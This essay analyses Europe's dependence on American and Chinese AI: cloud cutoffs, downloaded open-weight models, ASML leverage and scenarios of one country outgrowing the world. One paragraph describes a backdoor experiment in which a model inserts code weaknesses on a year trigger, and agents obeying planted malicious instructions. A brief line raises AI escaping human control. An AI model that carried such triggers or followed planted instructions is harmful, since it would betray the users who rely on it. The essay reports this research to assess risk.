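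Europe can also buy "sovereign" services from the American companies it wants to depend on less. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all reintroduced such offers for European customers, but Sukumar (2025), in *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, is sceptical of them. Stanford HAI also found that such products often only repackage dependence. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. A local data centre with local staff makes a cutoff slower and more awkward, but an American parent company still has to obey American law.

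CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* cites recent statements suggesting that cloud services would run for at least six months after Washington triggered a "kill switch", which would leave time for diplomacy, whereas users of Fable had one evening. A similar notice period for AI models would remove much of the danger to Europe with very few drawbacks, but only the US government could guarantee one.

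European politics is another obstacle. In March 2026 the Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act under the motto "Buy European". After months of negotiation with member states, the general preference for European products had shrunk to minimum quotas in particular sectors, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy*. Governments that hesitate to favour European suppliers in peacetime may find it hard to keep paying for a second-best AI industry.

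Europe can therefore probably build enough compute to run good models for its hospitals, ministries and power companies, but it is unlikely to keep training models as capable as the best American ones. That makes the supply of models trained by others important.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

An open-weight model is a set of files. Once a European hospital has copied them to its own servers, it can run the model without contacting the maker, and every question and answer stays inside the building. The maker can stop publishing new versions or change the licence for them, but neither it nor the Chinese government can delete the hospital's copy. The hospital can also retrain the model on its own records, which a customer of a hosted model can do only on the supplier's terms.

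The hardware is affordable for an institution, though not for most households. Kimi K2, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. If each takes up four bits, or half a byte, the model needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model and its working data. A gigafactory with 100,000 of these chips could run 12,500 copies at once, each serving many users.

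Reiners thinks Europeans may find Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible, because the models perform about as well as American ones and cost much less to run. American companies use them too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters, and warned that removing the models later would take years. Washington would struggle to portray a European hospital as disloyal for using Kimi while companies in San Francisco were also using Chinese models.

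"Comparable" is too generous for the hardest work, however. In the British and American test of July 2026, Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest American models. This looks like an enormous gap, but a small difference in reliability can produce it. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with the same probability, *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is *p*³², so

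*p* = 0.10^(1/32) ≈ 0.93 for Kimi K3

*p* = 0.65^(1/32) ≈ 0.987 for the best American models

Kimi K3 would then fail at about 7 per cent of steps and the American models at just over 1 per cent. These figures are rough, because real steps differ in difficulty. On these figures, a user with short tasks, such as summarising a document or checking one program, would probably notice little difference. The gap would probably be large for anyone who needs a model to work alone through a long task, which is closer to what defending a national power grid involves.

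Some dependence remains after the download. A model's information about software flaws goes out of date, so its owner will want new versions, and Moonshot could keep the next one on its own servers. Beijing could also forbid Chinese companies to publish their best weights, perhaps to deny them to rivals. The owner's servers will need replacing too, and most of the suitable chips are currently American. A European institution with its own chips and a downloaded model is safe from a sudden cutoff by either great power, but its position gets worse every year that it cannot update the model and replace the chips.

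Hidden flaws are harder to assess. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Someone who downloads a model can inspect every number in it and still not be able to tell whether it contains such a trigger. Flaws caused by carelessness may be more common than deliberate ones. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. That model is now old, and the centre belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but a careful buyer would run the same test on newer models.

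European policy has been moving against Chinese suppliers in general. The proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would restrict Huawei, ZTE and others across 18 sectors, according to an article from the Swiss business school IMD. The article argues that replacing one foreign supplier with another only changes "the jurisdiction of dependence". That is true of a telecoms network that needs its maker's engineers, and of a Chinese model running on Chinese servers. It is less true of open-weight models that Europeans have already downloaded, because they can keep running them without permission from the developer's government. The best open models are currently Chinese, but Europe could also fall back on those from Mistral or from American companies, such as the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025.

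### Pooling with other middle powers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. According to Reiners, the EU and Canada already plan to work more closely to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitale Außenpolitik* (2026) proposes common standards for digital sovereignty among Europe, other middle powers and partners in the Global South.

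Sharing the cost of a frontier model gives countries relief from rising costs for only a few years, unless the group keeps adding members or costs stop rising so quickly. Suppose ten countries split the cost equally. At the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski give, the total becomes ten times as large within about two to three years, and each country's share is then as large as the whole cost was at the start.

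A coalition can do more by concentrating on things that don't require it to lead. It could test open-weight models for hidden flaws once instead of thirty times, keep reserve compute that any member may use in an emergency, and negotiate as one customer. A group that buys a large share of American AI services might get a notice period from Washington, which Germany alone cannot. But members differ in how exposed they are. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so it would risk more in a quarrel than the EU would. Washington can also offer individual members better terms than the group gets, much as it promoted the UAE.

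Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy rather than a single replacement for American AI. One version would use the best American models for most work, keep a tested open-weight model on domestic servers for essential services, and develop specialised models with allies where a gap would be dangerous. A power company might use Mythos every day but practise with the reserve model twice a year, as hospitals do with backup generators. This strategy would cost far less than a European frontier model. It also answers Helberg, because Europe does not have to copy the frontier to manage without it for a few months. It would not help much in a long break with Washington, because the reserve model and the chips it runs on would become outdated.

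### ASML and mutual dependence

Meyers (2026) suggests in *Europe's tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk not building strength* that Europe should focus less on replacing foreign technology and more on making things that foreigners cannot do without. The clearest example is ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Nvidia's AI chips depend on these machines. ASML gets the machines' mirrors from a German company, Zeiss, so Europe controls two steps that nobody else can perform.

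Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, adds that Europe is a vast market for American technology and also helps produce it, and argues that the United States should offer its allies a stake in building the future instead of exploiting their dependence. If Washington abused its position, it would damage its own supply chain. Governments on both sides know this, and it probably restrains them.

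The two sides' threats work at very different speeds, though:

| Cutoff | Who can order it | What keeps working | When the loss becomes serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted American models | Washington | Only answers already saved | Within hours |
| American cloud services | Washington | Perhaps everything, for about six months | After some months |
| American AI chips | Washington | Chips already installed | Over one to three years |
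| Dutch chipmaking machines | The Hague | Machines already installed, while servicing lasts | Over several years, or sooner if servicing stops |

Suppose losing American models cost Europe €10 billion a month from the first week, while a ban on ASML's machines cost the United States nothing for a year and €30 billion a month after that. In a two-month dispute, Europe would lose €20 billion and the United States nothing, even though the ban would eventually cost three times as much per month. Europe could win only if it was willing to hold out for well over a year and Washington believed it would.

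Using the threat would also be awkward. A ban would first hit TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, whose chips Europe buys. ASML builds a key part of its machines' light source in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against ASML directly. The Dutch government issues the export licences, so the other EU countries would have to persuade it to sacrifice the country's most valuable company for a common cause.

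So far the United States has made more use of this chokepoint than Europe has. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let an export licence for ASML's first extreme ultraviolet machine for China lapse, and the machine never shipped. In 2023, again after American pressure, it began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines. ASML lost Chinese sales as a result and publicly doubted that the restrictions made sense. The Dutch government also had its own security concerns about China, but it probably would not have acted in 2019 if the United States had not asked.

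Mutual dependence is therefore compatible with hierarchy. The United States needed West German territory to defend Europe during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union needed East Germany at least as much. Leading states usually need something from their subordinates, which is why they command them. The relationship is hierarchical if only one side gives orders. The Netherlands has changed whom ASML may sell to at Washington's request, but no European government has changed whom Nvidia may sell to.

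That hierarchy is narrow, covering only one country's exports of one kind of machine to China. On most other questions about AI, Europe and the United States still bargain as unequal partners. The EU joined Pax Silica with an assurance that it could keep its own export policy, and its members objected when Washington tried to widen the partnership. The joint list of technologies that the San Francisco signatories plan to draw up could test that assurance. If the list covers what ASML still sells to China, and the Netherlands stops those sales against its wishes, the EU will have copied American export controls despite the assurance.

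## A projected case: one country far ahead in AI

Europe can bargain with Washington partly because it could manage for a while with models somewhat worse than the best American ones. It could not manage if one country's AI became so much better than everyone else's that substitutes were of little use. No country has such a lead now, and nobody knows whether one ever will. Most writers imagine the United States as the leader, though some allow that it could be China. They also usually assume that AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, which is far more capable than any person.

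### Four steps from a lead to a hierarchy

The route from a lead in AI to a global hierarchy would have four steps:

1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research, so better systems produce further improvements faster.
2. The country with the best systems improves them fastest, and its lead grows.
3. Other countries come to need those systems for economic growth and defence.
4. The leader supplies them on conditions, and the others comply because they have no adequate alternative.

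*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* states the first two steps most strongly. It argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar claims, including the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of mere months could be decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says only that a small American lead may compound. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers will never catch up if AI development keeps needing colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI can rapidly improve itself.

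The first step does not guarantee the second, because improvements may get harder to find. Suppose that doubling a system's ability doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, it arrives in half the time. If it takes three times as much research, it arrives in 50% more time, so progress slows and followers have a chance to close the gap.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

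Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leader could become dominant without attacking anyone. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates this with the equation

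*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the larger economy reaches 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 after 40 years, and the smaller one reaches 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7. The larger economy began twice as big and is now six times as big. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Forethought acknowledges.

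Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, so the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could pass that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25 per cent share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

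No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would suffer too. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Forethought replies that if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

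A bloc might also hesitate to outgrow other countries because this would set a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could reassure the members, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

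### An invented example

A simpler calculation with steady growth rates gives a feel for the speeds involved. Suppose the leader has 25 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's starts at 25 ÷ 75, or one third, and each year it is multiplied by 1.30 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.262. At 90 per cent of world output, the ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, which is 27 times its starting value. So

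1.262^*t* = 27

*t* = ln 27 ÷ ln 1.262 ≈ 14 years

By then the leader's economy is about 39 times its original size. The rest of the world is about 50 per cent richer than it was, but it now produces only a tenth of the total. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates:

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to half of world output | Years to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
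| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 | 27 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 5 |

The leader's share also depends on how long the gap in growth lasts. If the rest of the world also starts growing by 30 per cent a year after one year, the leader's share stops rising at 30 per cent. After a delay of five years it stops at 52 per cent, and after ten years at 77 per cent. If the others start growing by 40 per cent a year after five years, by copying what the leader has invented, they undo its whole gain in about 16 years.

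### Why output is not yet authority

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about 5 per cent. Yet Japan stayed outside China's tribute system, and Britain defeated China in the Opium War about twenty years later. A large economy can pay for a large army or offer a valuable market, but its government has to use these to give other states a reason to obey its commands.

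A leader that outgrew the world might even have less hold over some countries than before. To outgrow them, it has to keep its best technology from them and perhaps trade with them less, and a country that already lives without its exports has little to fear from losing them. To make other countries dependent, the leader has to supply them for years, which helps them grow and learn. It therefore has to choose, at least partly, between outgrowing other countries and making them dependent on it.

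Hosted models make this choice easier. The leader can sell a model's answers without handing over the model, and can withdraw the service within hours, as Washington did in June 2026. It could also spend its wealth on weapons and use them to threaten countries that buy nothing from it. If those countries obeyed, that would be evidence of the leader's control, but they might never accept that it had a right to command them.

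### Middle powers as clients

A later essay from Forethought assumes that American companies develop superintelligence and run it in American data centres, under US jurisdiction. In this scenario, the United States becomes militarily dominant and might produce 99 per cent of world output. The British author fears that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would then be "supplicants", legally sovereign but reliant on American favour.

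According to the essay, these countries have bargaining power now because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. They could invest in American AI companies, host their data centres and insist on the same access as American customers. If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The most drastic proposal is a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. It is hard to imagine any American government accepting this.

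As a fallback, the essay suggests that middle powers demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to help crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a similar idea, writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how a model should behave. But whoever writes a specification can usually rewrite it. Forethought's essay accepts that a binding version would leave the United States unable to retrain or replace the AI, so Americans would have to permanently hand over much of their military and political power.

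*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is more pessimistic. It uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If each of these had an even chance and they were independent, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even if it succeeded, the client would have no recourse if its patron violated its sovereignty.

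That conclusion assumes that access to AI determines nearly everything else. If it does, ports, minerals and chipmaking machines will soon stop mattering, and clients will have nothing left to bargain with. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) examines the present, when such assets matter a great deal. It describes the UAE as dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because the country used its capital, energy and location to win concessions. Both descriptions could be right, since a partner can become a vassal once the leader no longer needs what the partner sells.

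### AI's part in AI research, and how closely China follows

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of the first step are already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. How much faster this could make research is uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that the paper cites, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But writing code is only part of research, and whatever people still have to do themselves will slow down the rest.

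The evidence for a widening national lead is weaker. The consultancy BCG reports that the best Chinese models have kept up with the American leaders since January 2025, although China has far less computing power. They are also much cheaper. In May 2026 China's top model, Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), against $11.25 for the top American one, GPT-5.5. If leads compounded as quickly as the strongest version of the argument requires, the gap between the two countries' models should be noticeably growing. It may still be growing without being visible to the public, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

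If neither country pulls away, two rival spheres will probably form. BCG finds that the American and Chinese systems are becoming incompatible. For instance, most programs written for Nvidia's chips need rewriting before they run on Huawei's. BCG expects both governments to press other countries to choose between them. China is already the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South, and for many of them Chinese AI may be the easier choice. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) agrees that staying non-aligned is getting harder, but adds that the two powers still depend on each other and that some "swing states" act as intermediaries.

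A third country with two suppliers can turn to one if the other asks for too much, which limits what either leader can demand. People who expect a single winner reply that this balance could end suddenly if one side automated its research a few months before the other. That is possible, but Chinese companies can use AI for research too, so the winner would need a head start large enough to stay ahead of a rival that was also speeding up.

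### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, in tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in encryption methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods.

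Three American agencies had announced the discoveries on 2 December without naming the companies. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

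This is the best evidence so far that other countries may need the leader's AI for their defence. The first government to learn of such a flaw can protect its own networks and perhaps read other people's messages. The US government could decide when to tell Britain, one of its closest allies. Such information could become part of Lake's bargain, as protection that a leader gives to loyal subordinates and withholds from others. But there is no sign that Washington asked Britain for anything in return.

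The advantage may also be short-lived. Anyone can adopt the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses, and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. A country that hears the warning can therefore protect itself without American permission, although replacing old equipment takes years. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a Chinese company could too. Anthropic and OpenAI both point out that laboratories outside America also do research.

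The US government also learns what the strongest models can do before other governments do. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of those models. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government and the companies also coordinated their public statements about the flaws. To judge how far ahead the United States is, an ally has to rely largely on what the US government chooses to tell it.

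### Slow adoption and copying

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits how quickly AI can affect the economy, even if its capabilities improve fast. A hospital can install a better diagnostic model in a day but spend years working out who is responsible for its mistakes.

The economic record fits this view. American output per hour has grown by only about 2 per cent a year on average since the Second World War, even though computers and the internet arrived in that time. If the leading country in the invented example grew by 4 per cent a year and everyone else by 3 per cent, it would take about 340 years to reach 90 per cent of world output.

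Physical limits could slow growth too. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect a country's AI capabilities to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off as electricity, water, chips or skilled workers run short. Foreign resources can delay this, so the countries that supply them would keep some influence over the leader.

One reply is that the leading country does not need its whole economy to change. Its AI companies, army and intelligence agencies could adopt new systems long before its hospitals do, which might be enough for a military advantage. New companies staffed mostly by AI could also grow without waiting for old ones to reorganise. This is a good reply about power, but it gives less support to the outgrowth argument, which requires the leader to produce most of the world's goods and services.

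Forethought itself finds copying the most convincing objection. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, and buyers could train their own models on its answers or take American robots apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group could also take over the US government and pursue dominance for its own sake. Forethought is unsure whether copying would stop the United States or a US-led bloc from passing 90 per cent.

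A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research. No human researchers would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe, and a country with better AI would also be harder to hack. This may be true of research methods, but not of products, since foreign buyers can study the robots that the leading country sells them.

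### Nuclear weapons and preventive war

Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with a decisive AI advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to this. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a nearly perfect missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, replies that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures to such methods, though neither claim can be tested yet.

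Rivals might also attack before the leader's advantage became decisive. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that they would if they could see they were going to lose. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if an opponent's AI were visibly improving itself. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, which makes misjudgement more likely, and secrecy about unreleased models probably increases the risk.

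A nuclear-armed state can deter an invasion, but it can hardly threaten nuclear war to get its access to an AI model renewed. If the leader became dominant through growth and trade, it might never give its rivals an occasion to use their weapons. Those weapons would then rule out some commands, such as an order to give up territory, but the leader could still set conditions on access to its technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, including both likely leaders, so either leader could place most of the world under its authority and leave the other eight nuclear states partly or wholly outside it.

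### Singleton or world state

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) includes taxation and the allocation of territory among the matters that a singleton controls. A country far ahead in AI might be able to ward off every challenger by stopping anyone else from building frontier AI, while still leaving other governments to set their own taxes and keep their borders. That would be a global hierarchy but, by Bostrom's definition, not yet a singleton. It could become one if the leading country used its position to issue more and more commands.

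Bostrom also counts a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine as a possible singleton. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI that escaped human control might become the ruler. The leading country would then be a subordinate like the others.

Alexander Wendt, whose work with Friedheim on East Germany treated authority as something that shapes identities, expects a different end. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, guesses that a world state will emerge within about a century. One cause is technological. States that fear each other develop ever more destructive weapons, and this makes war between them harder to tolerate. But nuclear deterrence can make a stand-off bearable, so Wendt adds a second cause, the desire of people and groups for others to recognise them as independent subjects with rights. He describes five stages:

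| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
| System of states | States recognise no rights in one another and may conquer one another |
| Society of states | States recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars |
| World society | Recognition extends to individuals in other states |
| Collective security | States treat a threat to one as a threat to all |
| World state | A common authority makes binding decisions about organised violence |

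Members of Wendt's world state could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, and he thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify. But members would have to regard the world state's authority as legitimate. If one country led in AI and its client states obeyed only because they had no alternative, the arrangement would not be a world state in Wendt's sense, however many countries it covered.

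Wendt also predicts that such a leader would not last. A conqueror might unite the world by force, but the people it conquered would eventually try to break away if it did not recognise them as equals. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim of inevitability, arguing that human free will has power over almost everything except death. The objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to the claim that an AI race must end with a single ruler.

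Bostrom disagrees with Wendt about whether domination can last. He thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable by preventing internal challenges. Wendt's argument relies partly on the difficulty of ruling unwilling people, and past rulers needed many of those people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A leader whose AI did most of that work would need them much less. Wendt also argues, following Hegel, that recognition from people one does not respect is worth little, so a ruler has a reason to treat subordinates as equals. This reason alone seems very unlikely to persuade a government to give up its supremacy.
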